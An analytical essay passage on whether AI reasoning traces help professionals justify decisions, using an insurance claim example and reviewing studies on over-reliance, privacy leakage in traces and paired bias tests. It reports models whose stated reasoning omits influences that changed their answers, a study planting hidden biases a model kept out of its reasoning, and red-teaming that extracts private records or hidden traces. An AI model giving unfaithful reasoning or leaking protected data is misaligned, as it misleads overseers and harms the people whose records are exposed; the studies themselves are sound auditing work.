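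A good reputation is not enough reason to trust a tool. London wanted regulators to restrict each system to specific tasks on which testing had established its accuracy, with trials against standard care beforehand and audits afterwards. Hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had independently evaluated it did not meet that standard. The insurer may not meet it either, since nobody has told the assessor how often the claims tool is right.

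One difficulty for London's view is that a tool's average accuracy may not apply to the particular case a professional is deciding. Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer tests the tool on 1,000 old claims and it gets 950 right. Forty of those claims were under policies like this claimant's, which cover inability to do one's own job. The tool got only 16 of the 40 right. The relevant accuracy for this claim is therefore 40%, and an assessor who defends the rejection by citing 95% is relying on results that mostly come from other kinds of policy.

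London could reply that the insurer should report accuracy separately for each kind of policy, which would fix this example. But cases can be unusual in too many ways for anyone to test them all. A patient with two rare diseases and a transplanted kidney may be the only one with that combination. Her doctor needs either to know whether the tool's recommendation took the transplant into account or to have enough evidence about her to judge the recommendation without knowing that.

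London himself discussed a case that shows how mechanism can matter. A neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They were, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, but concluding that they needed less care would have been dangerous. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replied that the network had correctly predicted deaths under existing practice, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. That seems right, but somebody still had to notice the pattern, and it is better to find it by reading a model's rules before patients die.

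Another reply to London concerns contestability, the ability of someone affected by a decision to challenge it. A claimant who is told only that the tool is right 95% of the time has nothing to dispute. If the insurer tells her that she lost because she could do desk work, she can answer that desk work is irrelevant under her policy. What the law entitles her to is a separate question, but anyone reviewing the decision, including the assessor's manager, also needs a reason that can be challenged. This reply supports giving her the insurer's evidence and rule, but it doesn't show that she or the assessor needs the model's trace.

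London's argument also carries over poorly from medicine to insurance. He limited it to fields where people don't fully understand the causes at work, as when a drug helps for reasons nobody knows. An insurance policy is a set of written rules, and rejecting a claim is correct only if those rules support it. In insurance, and similarly in law, the professional therefore needs grounds, meaning evidence and rules, however accurate the tool has been. In medicine, a well-tested tool can sometimes justify a decision without them, at least for a patient like those in the tests.

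### Whether the trace contains the grounds

Premise 3 is weaker. If it is a claim about mechanism, it assumes that traces are faithful, but in the hint tests many traces left out an influence that had changed the answer. If it is a claim about evidence, it is only sometimes true. A trace that quotes the right clause of the policy contains good grounds, but one that confuses two kinds of policy does not. Seeing the confused trace would not justify the rejection, though it might prevent it.

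An unfaithful trace can still help a professional justify a decision. Suppose union membership tipped the model towards rejecting a different claim, but its trace cites a clause that does exclude that claim. The trace gives the wrong reason for the model's recommendation, but the assessor can read the clause, confirm that it applies and defend the decision on that basis. Reading one trace can't show whether insurers treat union members' claims more strictly than other people's.

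The argument fails as it stands, because a professional can usually justify a decision without the trace if the evidence is available and there is time to examine it. People who investigate the tool itself, such as the vendor's engineers or an outside auditor, have a much better claim to see traces, because they are studying how it produces its output.

### An experiment on displayed reasoning

More practically, a vendor might display the reasoning because people who see it may make better decisions. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with people who knew something important that the AI did not.

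The researchers recruited 752 people online to play hiring managers. Each résumé had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The right answers came from a formula that weighted these scores 1, 1.2 and 1.5, so fit mattered most. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same ten but never received the fit scores. Participants didn't see the fit scores for the first 20 candidates either. They did see them for the last 20, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked this information. Participants decided on each candidate alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and never learned which ones were correct.

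Some participants saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". Others watched a brief version of the AI's reasoning appear word by word, or an extensive version with three lines of reasoning that reached the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, fit score hidden | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, fit score visible | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
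| Accuracy gained once the fit score was visible | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The researchers designed the task so that people who could see the fit score would be more accurate than the AI. Participants sensibly followed the AI less when they had the score, but the drop was smaller among those who also saw the AI's reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning crowded out what the participants knew. Brief reasoning had about the same effect as extensive reasoning, so shortening it would not have solved the problem.

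The effect was modest. The fit score still helped every group a great deal, and seeing the reasoning reduced that gain by two or three points out of 18. Part of the reduction may have arisen because the groups that saw the reasoning had less room to improve. The gain is measured from each group's accuracy before the fit score appeared, and displayed reasoning had already raised accuracy slightly in those earlier rounds, when the AI was the better judge.

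The participants weren't experts either. They had learned an artificial task a few minutes earlier, and nobody's job depended on the result. A recruiter with twenty years' experience might be surer of their own impression of a candidate. Chen, Gao and Liang point out that experts could also be more susceptible if the reasoning uses authoritative-sounding jargon from their field.

The experiment is still relevant to professionals, because the AI's reasoning could mislead people without containing a mistake. It could be sensible about education and experience but lack a fact that wasn't in the AI's input. An assessor may have phoned the claimant's employer and learned that her shifts often leave her in sole charge of the warehouse. If the call isn't in the file, the tool won't take it into account, and a page of orderly reasoning may make the call seem less important than it is. Deciding independently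 first didn't remove the effect in the experiment, so it may not protect the assessor either.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, found something similar outside the laboratory. In their field experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations to take further. Some worked alone, some saw a bare AI recommendation, and some also saw a written rationale. Both kinds of AI support improved screening compared with working alone. The rationale made evaluators follow the recommendation more often, but Lane and colleagues found no improvement in decision quality over the bare recommendation. They also saw signs that the rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. Unconventional ideas are probably the easiest to argue against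 persuasively, which may explain this pattern.

### Explanations shown to doctors

The evidence from doctors is more favourable, though complicated. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI support. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

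Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being better able to judge whether the advice was right.

Their figures only partly support that explanation. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, so some of the benefit probably came from better advice. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases on which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. As they point out, that also removed the cases where the advice made the most difference. The figures also don't show that the reasoning made the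 radiologists better at resisting errors. They followed wrong step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time, about as often as they followed a wrong single diagnosis (25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether its brief explanation was correct).

The ranked list was clearly worse in this respect. Radiologists adopted its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases when it was wrong. A list of alternatives may fail to encourage critical thinking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see five named options may assume the list is complete and stop looking for others.

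In a skin diagnosis study described in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), expertise seems to matter more than whether the AI explains its answer. Lay participants who received wrong advice lost 14.6% in accuracy when they saw only the AI's answer and 21.1% when a language model also explained it. Primary care physicians resisted wrong explanations much better. Explanations did not improve their accuracy more than the answer alone did. It rose by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. But explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, which could help a doctor decide whether to order another test or ask a colleague.

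### How well people spot a flaw

Displayed reasoning can prevent an error only if the reader notices what is wrong with it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 online participants to each read one piece of an AI's reasoning about a moral situation shown in a picture and a short text. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and introduced one kind of flaw into the rest.

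| What the researchers did to the reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.5% |
| Removed a necessary step or premise | 39.4% |
| Added an invented detail | 66.3% |
| Added a contradiction | 69.0% |

Omissions were by far the hardest flaw to notice, and they were also the most common kind in the reasoning that Park and colleagues collected from six models. Assessors probably miss more errors at work, because nobody stops them after each paragraph to ask whether it contains one. A confident tone cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%, perhaps by making readers less careful, but it didn't make them any more likely to agree with the verdict or trust the model.

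The tool's paragraph about desk work is flawed mainly because it omits that the policy's test concerns the claimant's own job. The paragraph is consistent, and the condition may well be compatible with desk work, so reading more carefully would not help an assessor who didn't already know or suspect what the test was.

The layout of a model's reasoning makes some difference to how well people check it, but they don't necessarily prefer the layout that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in some reasoning steps and compared six layouts with 50 participants. Participants preferred reasoning organised as a plan or as a series of smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in a plain step-by-step account. With the preferred layouts, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and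 sometimes trusted the reasoning highly while being unwilling to check it. A vendor that asked assessors which layout they liked could easily choose one that makes errors harder to find.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had almost no way to check the AI's answers. They gave high-school graduates questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, most of which the participants couldn't solve. Each participant saw eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and judged which were right. Each format had 25 participants. The shares for wrong answers below are calculated from the accuracy that the researchers reported.

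| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against really help people to tell the difference. But in their table, participants who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was the same as with arguments for and against (60.4%). With about 200 judgements for each format, though, differences of six or seven points could easily be due to chance. The experiment does show fairly clearly that none of the formats helped much when people couldn't check the answer,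 since guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

The two formats with equal accuracy would still suit different jobs. Arguments for and against seem preferable where accepting a wrong recommendation is worse than rejecting a correct one. Participants who recognised a problem benefited most from traces and their summaries, while those who couldn't solve it did best with arguments on both sides. Traces may therefore be more useful to specialists than to generalists.

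### When explanations make checking cheaper

Much of this evidence makes sense if an explanation helps by making the answer easier to check. Lim and colleagues cite research by Fok and Weld for the view that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and other research for the point that people verify only when it takes little enough effort. For example, solving a maze may take ten minutes, but anyone can follow a drawn solution in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall, without knowing how it was found.

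A quicker check could make checking worthwhile for the assessor. If a tool is wrong on two claims in 100, and showing the clause it relies on cuts each check from five minutes to one, finding each error takes an average of 50 minutes instead of 250. This assumes that the quick check catches the same errors as the slow one, which it won't if the clause distracts the assessor from the real mistake.

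An explanation can also make people feel less need to check. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 online participants received AI advice on classifying prices, with or without an explanation of which features had affected it. Explanations directly reduced the number of right judgements that people gave up for wrong advice. But they also made the AI seem more competent and shifted some of the perceived responsibility onto it, and both changes were associated with giving up more right judgements. The shift in responsibility is bad for a professional even when the advice is good, because the professional still has to answer for the decision.

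People also vary in how much they use the evidence they are shown. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking in which participants who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less, although trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People who readily accept a bad recommendation may therefore be less likely to open the source that would correct it.

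Sources differ from explanations because the reader can inspect them without having to trust the model. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier research in which access to sources could help people identify wrong answers, but citations could also raise trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found both effects among 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians each answered 16 exam-style questions. They then saw a tool's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and decided again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

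Whether the physicians thought a passage supported the tool's answer strongly influenced whether they accepted it. When they had been wrong and the tool was right, they switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a passage supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they thought none did. When they had been right and the tool was wrong, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a passage supported the tool, and in 2 of 25 if they thought none did. In those 15 cases, a convincing citation may have led the physician to accept wrong advice.

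The physicians had reason to consider the citations, because apparent support was a useful if imperfect guide to whether the tool was right. In disagreements where either the physician or the tool was right, the tool was right in 121 of 144 cases with apparent support and 50 of 75 without it. The physicians also lost more right answers by rejecting good advice that seemed unsupported (33) than by accepting bad advice that seemed supported (15). Which error is worse depends on the patient. Chanda and colleagues are rightly cautious about the smaller numbers, and they can't say that the citations caused the difference because they did not vary citation quality or include a group without citations.

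They suggest that the trouble comes from passages that are about the right disease or drug but don't establish the answer. The physicians had few ways to recognize these passages, because the researchers had asked them not to consult other material, removed the names of the guidelines and textbook, and used the same model that had written the answers to highlight the relevant sentences. A doctor at work could open the whole guideline and might find that the highlighted sentence applies only to children.

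### Checkable grounds

The professional needs checkable grounds, meaning the facts and rules the recommendation depends on. Each is stated separately, has a source the professional can open, and is specific enough that finding it false would undermine the recommendation. The US Food and Drug Administration uses a related idea for some clinical software when it asks whether a doctor can independently review the basis of a recommendation. If a persuasive account gives no sources to check, the reader can judge little except how plausible it sounds, even if it is true and well argued.

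The claims tool could have given its recommendation in either form.

| Point | Persuasive account | Checkable grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | She has completed the waiting period | Last day worked 9 January 2026, plus 13 weeks, is 10 April 2026 |
| Rule | She has not shown incapacity | The definition of incapacity, quoted in full with a link to this claimant's policy |
| Medical facts | Her condition does not rule out desk-based work | The doctor's sentences about what she can and can't do in her present job |

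The account in the middle column is shorter and reads better. The right-hand column gives the assessor three things to check, which would take perhaps two minutes.

Checkable grounds don't make the tool more accurate, but they can help the assessor catch its errors. If the tool quotes the real definition from this claimant's policy, the assessor can see that it refers to the claimant's own job and that the recommendation doesn't follow. If the tool invents a definition, as the solicitors' tool invented an insolvency rule, the link will lead to a page without those words. A genuine definition from another customer's policy is more dangerous because it would look exactly like a supporting citation. An assessor who read only the quoted sentence could be misled, like the physicians who gave up right answers. The link therefore has to open the claimant's own policy, and someone has to check the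 definition there.

None of this requires the trace. A vendor that rents its model from a company that withholds traces could still make the tool quote the policy and link to it, and use ordinary software to confirm that the policy contains the quoted words. A vendor that did have the trace could use it to find points to check, but the assessor would do better with three lines and three links than with several pages of the model's reasoning.

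Reasons that a professional can check help less when the facts and rules don't determine the answer. A lawyer can check the estimated costs and likely delay behind advice to settle, but can't look up whether settling is right for this client. In such cases a tool may help most by giving arguments on both sides, which the lawyer can take to the client, who has to weigh them.

The grounds a tool gives for a recommendation also don't reveal everything that influenced it. Suppose the tool searches more thoroughly for reasons to reject a claim when the claimant belongs to a union, and the reasons it finds are sound. An assessor who checks the rejections will find each one justified, while similar claims from non-members go through because the tool searched them less thoroughly. Nobody could discover this from a single claimant's file.

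## Sensitive fields that leak or sway the recommendation

In the disability claim, the tool had no reason to send the claimant's union membership to a model. This is a simple case of sensitive-field exposure, in which a sensitive field reaches a model, person, log or decision that has no need for it or no right to it. The term is descriptive, not legal, so calling something an exposure doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law. Several established terms partly overlap with it.

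Special-category data is personal data that the GDPR bars organisations from processing unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. It covers race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. All three of the claimant's sensitive fields qualify. Her earnings don't, although she might mind a neighbour learning her salary more than her union membership.

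Protected health information is the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act's term for identifiable health information that healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors hold. Under that law, the claimant's diagnosis would be protected health information in her doctor's files but generally not in a disability-income insurer's, because the rules don't count that kind of insurance as a health plan.

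Professional confidentiality depends on the relationship with the client rather than the kind of fact. A lawyer must keep a client's plan to move house confidential, even though it isn't usually classed as sensitive data. The duty restricts whom the lawyer may tell, but it does little to stop an undisclosed fact from distorting a recommendation.

### Unneeded input, leaks and improper influence

An unneeded input is a field that the model receives but the task doesn't require. A claimant's union membership becomes an unneeded input as soon as the tool sends it to the model, even if the model ignores it and nobody reads it. A leak happens when a field reaches someone who isn't entitled to it, such as another customer or a vendor's engineer browsing the logs. Improper influence happens when a field changes the recommendation but shouldn't.

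Any of these can occur without the others. The diagnosis belongs in the prompt, but it can still leak or improperly influence the recommendation. For example, the tool might treat the claimant's depression as evidence that she can't work, but also rate her reported earnings as less credible because its training text often describes people with depression as unreliable. The insurer can't solve this by deleting the diagnosis, because the claim depends on it.

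Whether an influence is improper depends on the policy and the law. Under the claimant's policy, the diagnosis should matter only through what the illness prevents her from doing. Some other policies pay for mental illness for only a limited period, and a tool applying that term would correctly treat depression differently from a back injury. Any unfairness in the term would be a fault in the policy rather than the tool.

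### From the record to the prompt

The diagnosis comes from the insurer's claim record, which the assessor is entitled to read. Software currently copies all ten fields into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The safeguard at this step is field selection, which means including only the fields that the task requires. Leaving out union membership should not reduce accuracy.

Leaving out the diagnosis is riskier. The insurer could send only the doctor's sentences about what the claimant can't do at work, and for many claims that would probably be enough. But the model couldn't detect that the policy excludes the claimant's illness, or that the restrictions in the letter make little sense for the condition. The insurer can measure the effect on accuracy by running old claims with known outcomes through the tool, with and without the diagnosis, and counting the errors.

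Masking replaces an item with a placeholder before the prompt leaves the insurer. Masking the claimant's name in the doctor's letter should barely reduce accuracy, because the right decision doesn't depend on who she is. But it gives her limited protection, since a colleague could easily recognise a 46-year-old warehouse shift supervisor who last worked on 9 January 2026. Masking the diagnosis protects her more, but it withholds the same information from the model as leaving the field out.

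### What models repeat in their traces

Once the diagnosis is in the prompt, the model may copy it into its reasoning trace, even if the answer refers only to "the reported condition". In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They gave models 20 invented profiles, each with 26 fields such as age and health conditions, and asked whether a given field should be shared in a situation such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. They also told the models to use placeholders instead of personal data in their reasoning.

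The eight reasoning models mostly failed to follow the instruction. They used placeholders in at most 5.4% of their traces, and usually in fewer than 1%, but wrote out at least one real item in 19% to 78% of them. In a sample of these traces checked by hand, about three-quarters of the leaks were plain repetition, such as a model writing down the user's age when asked about it.

A tool that has to consider the diagnosis will probably mention it in its reasoning trace. If only the assessor can read the trace, nobody learns anything new, but the diagnosis is exposed if the trace reaches people who can't see the prompt. In the tests by Green and colleagues, reasoning leaked into the final answer 5.55% of the time on average, and in about a quarter of attempts, deliberately extracting the trace revealed items that extracting the prompt had not.

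When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens (words or word-fragments) instead of 175, the privacy score of the models' answers rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data also rose, by about 12 points. An insurer that checked only the answers would have concluded that longer reasoning improved privacy.

Green and colleagues also tested how masking affects privacy and utility. They let each model reason, replaced the personal data in the trace with placeholders, and then let the model write its answer. On average, the privacy score rose by 3.13 points and the utility score fell by 8.13. Utility here means how often the model shared a field that it should have shared, so the drop isn't an estimate of how many more claims a tool would get wrong. The change in utility ranged from a loss of 15 points for two models to a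 gain of 5 for DeepSeek-R1. An insurer that only wants safer storage can avoid this loss by masking the trace after the model has answered.

In *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), Ahrend, Eder and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step answers increased leakage. They put eleven types of personal data into prompts for six models and ran 100 tests of each type. The models revealed the data in 52.3% of tests when they answered plainly and 86.3% when the prompt asked for reasoning steps. The rates varied widely by model. OpenAI's o3 rose from 16.8% to 63.7%, and Mixtral rose from 92.5% to 99.5%.

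These rates are weak evidence about accidental leaks, because the researchers asked the models for the data directly. They also didn't test diagnoses, only items such as names, phone numbers and credit card numbers, many of which have a recognisable form. Ahrend and colleagues compared four kinds of filter that search a trace before anyone sees it, and none was best across all models and lengths of reasoning. Their simplest filter could spot an email address by its "@", but a diagnosis such as "depression" is harder to detect because the word also appears in sentences about the economy. A language model might tell the difference, but if another company hosts it, that company also receives the diagnosis.

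The most relevant test for an insurer is in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026). He simulated assistants for five kinds of organisation, including a hospital and a health insurer. Each assistant's prompt contained the records of three invented people, including their diagnoses, and a rule to disclose personal data only to the person concerned. One of the three people then asked the assistant about another.

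Protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of replies with completed reasoning, depending on the model. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B, a small model, cut leaks in its answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies then contained a leak in either the reasoning or the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked in its answers but exposed a record in half of its replies. Gemma 4 31B did so in only 3%, so the choice of model can make a large difference. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

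A refusal can leak a diagnosis. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer a question about mental health for 75% of people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who didn't. If one person in five had such a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the chance that a given person had one from 20% to about 43%. A filter that searches for sensitive words would not catch this.

Otroshi Shahreza gave the assistants only the written rule as protection, so his figures don't show how often a properly secured system would leak. If the insurer's software checks who is asking and puts only that claimant's record into the prompt, the model has nobody else's diagnosis to reveal. This is a much better safeguard than an instruction. Better training may eventually help too, and *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) proposes a way to make models' reasoning easier to control, but insurers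 can already restrict what enters the prompt.

### Answers, logs and suppliers

The model's answer goes into the claim file, where access rights protect it. The assessor needs to see the diagnosis, but a colleague in payments needs only the amount and the date. Restricting access doesn't change the recommendation, though it can make errors harder to catch. A second reviewer who isn't allowed to read the medical evidence can check the arithmetic but can't tell whether the claimant can do her job.

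The tool's software probably also keeps a log of prompts, traces and answers so that engineers can investigate faults. Ahrend and colleagues count people who later get access to stored traces and logs as possible attackers, which seems right, because a log may gather thousands of diagnoses in one place. A retention limit deletes entries after a fixed period, which doesn't affect today's recommendation but can prevent the insurer from finding out why an old one was wrong. If the log lasts three months and the claimant appeals after eight, the exact text the model received may be gone. The insurer could keep the policy wording, the recommendation and a list of the fields it sent for longer than the diagnosis.

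In this case, the vendor and the company that hosts the model also have copies of the data. The same access rights and retention limits have to apply to those copies, or the insurer's own deletion won't achieve much. If the insurer ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the data would no longer go to the hosting company, and possibly not to the vendor either. That model might handle claims less accurately than the hosted one, which the insurer could test on old cases.

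Providers hide reasoning traces from customers partly to prevent copying, but any personal data in them remains. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reported that hidden traces from real sessions contained private data. An insurer that keeps encrypted traces it can't read should protect them as carefully as the claim file.

### Why deleting a field may not be enough

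All of these safeguards control where a field goes, but a fact can affect the recommendation even if its field never reaches the model. This happens through a proxy, which is another item in the record that carries some of the same information. The claimant's medication is a proxy for her diagnosis, and her occupation is a weaker proxy for her union membership.

Suppose 300 of an insurer's 1,000 claimants belong to a union. Of these members, 120 work in warehouses, as do 80 of the 700 non-members. A claimant picked at random has a 30% chance of being a member. If the claimant works in a warehouse, the chance is 60% (120 of 200). If the file also contains a covering letter from a union representative, the chance is close to 100%.

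A model can use such clues without anyone intending it. If the developers trained it on past decisions that were harsh on union members, it may learn to treat warehouse workers harshly. A language model may also infer membership from the covering letter and respond much as if it had been given the field. Deleting the field could spread the harm, since the 80 warehouse workers who don't belong to a union would get the same treatment as the 120 who do.

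Deleting every proxy isn't realistic either, because the assessor can't decide whether the claimant can do her own job without knowing what it is. Free text is even harder to clean. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) points out that in areas such as healthcare, race, ethnicity and gender may be implied in a text rather than stated. A doctor's note that mentions a patient's church or first language can reveal a good deal that isn't recorded in any field.

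### Testing two records that differ in one field

Running many claims with and without the union field is a paired test, since the two versions of each claim differ only in that field. The following numbers are invented.

| Version marked "union member" | Version with the field blank | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | 690 |
| Reject | Reject | 250 |
| Reject | Pay | 48 |
| Pay | Reject | 12 |
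| Total | | 1,000 |

The tool recommends paying 702 claims when the claimant is marked as a union member and 738 when the field is blank, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. The recommendation changed on 60 claims, going against the union member on 48 and in her favour on 12. This imbalance is evidence that the field influences the recommendation, because random variation between a language model's runs should have sent about 30 each way.

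Statisticians use McNemar's test to judge whether such a split could be chance. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(48 − 12)² ÷ (48 + 12) = 21.6

A result above 3.84 would come up by chance less than 5% of the time, and a result of 21.6 or higher less than once in 100,000. The insurer can therefore be fairly sure that the union field affects its tool.

The test doesn't show which claimants the field affected, because some of the 48 changes were probably random and nobody can identify those from a single pair of runs. To learn about one claimant, the insurer would have to run both versions of her claim many times. If the tool rejected it in 90 of 100 runs with the union field and 60 of 100 without, the field would clearly be affecting the recommendation on her claim.

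A paired test can also miss an influence whose effects cancel out. Union membership might lower the chances of warehouse workers and raise those of teachers, which is a reason to look at the results for each occupation separately. Proxies can also hide an influence. If both versions contain the union representative's covering letter, the model may infer membership in both, and blanking the field will then change very little. The insurer would have to remove the letter too, or write a version in which a relative helped with the form instead.

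A positive result doesn't prove the influence is improper. For example, if the insurer changed the field showing whether the claimant had completed the waiting period, the recommendation should change.

### Influence that the stated reasoning leaves out

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used paired tests to study hiring. They gave models real résumés, changed the details that signalled whether the candidate was Black or White and male or female, and asked whether to interview the person. Every prompt included an instruction against discrimination. In simple versions of the task, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by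 up to 12 percentage points.

The differences consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. An insurer that tested only for harm to union members could therefore miss a bias in their favour, which would be unfair to everyone else.

Small changes to the prompt made the bias appear and disappear. With the culture description from Meta's careers page, three commercial models had a racial gap of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap vanished when they had to reason first, then came back when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. A vendor's tests with a short prompt would therefore reveal little about a product that uses a long one. The insurer should run its paired tests on the tool exactly as its assessors use it.

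Karvonen and Marks then checked whether the model's reasoning revealed the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision changed with the candidate's race or gender on 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning never acknowledged either. Some of those changes may have been random, with no bias to acknowledge. But random changes should go both ways about equally, so they can't explain a gap of 10 to 11 points.

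The researchers also tested a proxy for race by anonymising the résumés and adding membership of a college's alumni network. Some candidates got Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others got Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college also suggests other things, such as prestige, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate these from race.

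Their best evidence that race was involved comes from changing the models' internal calculations. They used a separate set of texts to find one pattern in a model's calculations that differed between Black and White people, and another that differed between men and women. They then fixed both patterns at a neutral midpoint while the model read the résumés. This greatly reduced the effect of the college and brought bias below 2.5 points across their tests. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a standard test of general knowledge. The method looks promising as an alternative to deleting fields, but a vendor that rents a hosted model can't use it without access to the model's internal calculations, which it doesn't have.

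In these tests the researchers chose in advance which characteristics to study. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model read a few sample applications, proposed characteristics that might matter, and wrote paired versions of the applications. The researchers then applied McNemar's test to seven models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They looked for characteristics that changed the decisions but that the seven models seldom gave as a reason.

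One of their examples closely resembles the disability claim. Across 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as belonging to a minority religion rather than a majority one. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A loan officer who saw either explanation alone would probably have found it reasonable.

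The search also found influences that nobody had proposed in advance. Two of Google's Gemma models approved loans 3 to 5 percentage points more often when the application was formal in tone or suggested good English. English proficiency is a plausible proxy for where someone was born. Claimants also have to describe their illness in writing, so the same influences could affect their claims.

Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by secretly instructing a model to favour or penalise certain characteristics and to keep this out of its reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 planted biases. But it can find only biases that the language model proposes. Rewriting an application may also change more than the intended characteristic, and the researchers discarded 42% of the proposals for this reason. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or not, and recommend treating each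 result as something to investigate.

Both studies show that a model's reasoning can look neutral while a sensitive characteristic affects the result, and they found this in realistic documents rather than exam questions with planted hints. Neither establishes that an insurance tool would treat union members differently, because they tested other characteristics and other decisions, on models that have since been replaced.

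### Audit and privacy

If traces sometimes mention an improper influence, an auditor has good reason to read them. But anyone who reads a trace that repeats the diagnosis learns about the claimant's illness, so the risk depends largely on who reads it. Showing the trace to the assessor, who already knows the diagnosis, adds little exposure unless the trace also contains something the assessor shouldn't see. Storing it in a file that the whole department can open is much riskier.

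Masking the traces before an audit often removes the evidence the auditor needs. If software deletes every reference to unions, the auditor will find no sign that membership affected the recommendation. Replacing each reference with a label such as "union status" would preserve that sign, but if only members' traces mention the subject, the label reveals who is a member. It is probably better to show a few auditors the full text under a duty of confidentiality and let everyone else see a masked version or nothing.

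A paired test avoids much of this conflict because the auditor compares recommendations and doesn't have to read any traces. But it creates a different conflict, because removing sensitive fields protects the people in the records but leaves the insurer unable to identify union members and check whether its tool treats them fairly.

Removing a field can also harm the person it was meant to protect. If a hospital withholds a patient's pregnancy from a prescribing tool to protect her privacy, the tool might recommend a drug that is dangerous for the baby. None of the trace studies measured how often removing clinical facts leads to such errors, and the rate surely depends on the task.

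### What the law allows

The GDPR's data-minimisation rule, in Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. People often overlook the adequacy requirement. A prescribing tool that has no record of a patient's pregnancy has too little data for its purpose, while a claims tool that receives union membership has too much.

Because the rule depends on the purpose, it partly resolves the conflict over bias testing. Assessors don't need to know whether a claimant belongs to a union to decide the claim, but the insurer may need that information to check whether the tool is fair to union members. The insurer could therefore keep the field out of assessors' prompts and store it in a separate test set that few people can open.

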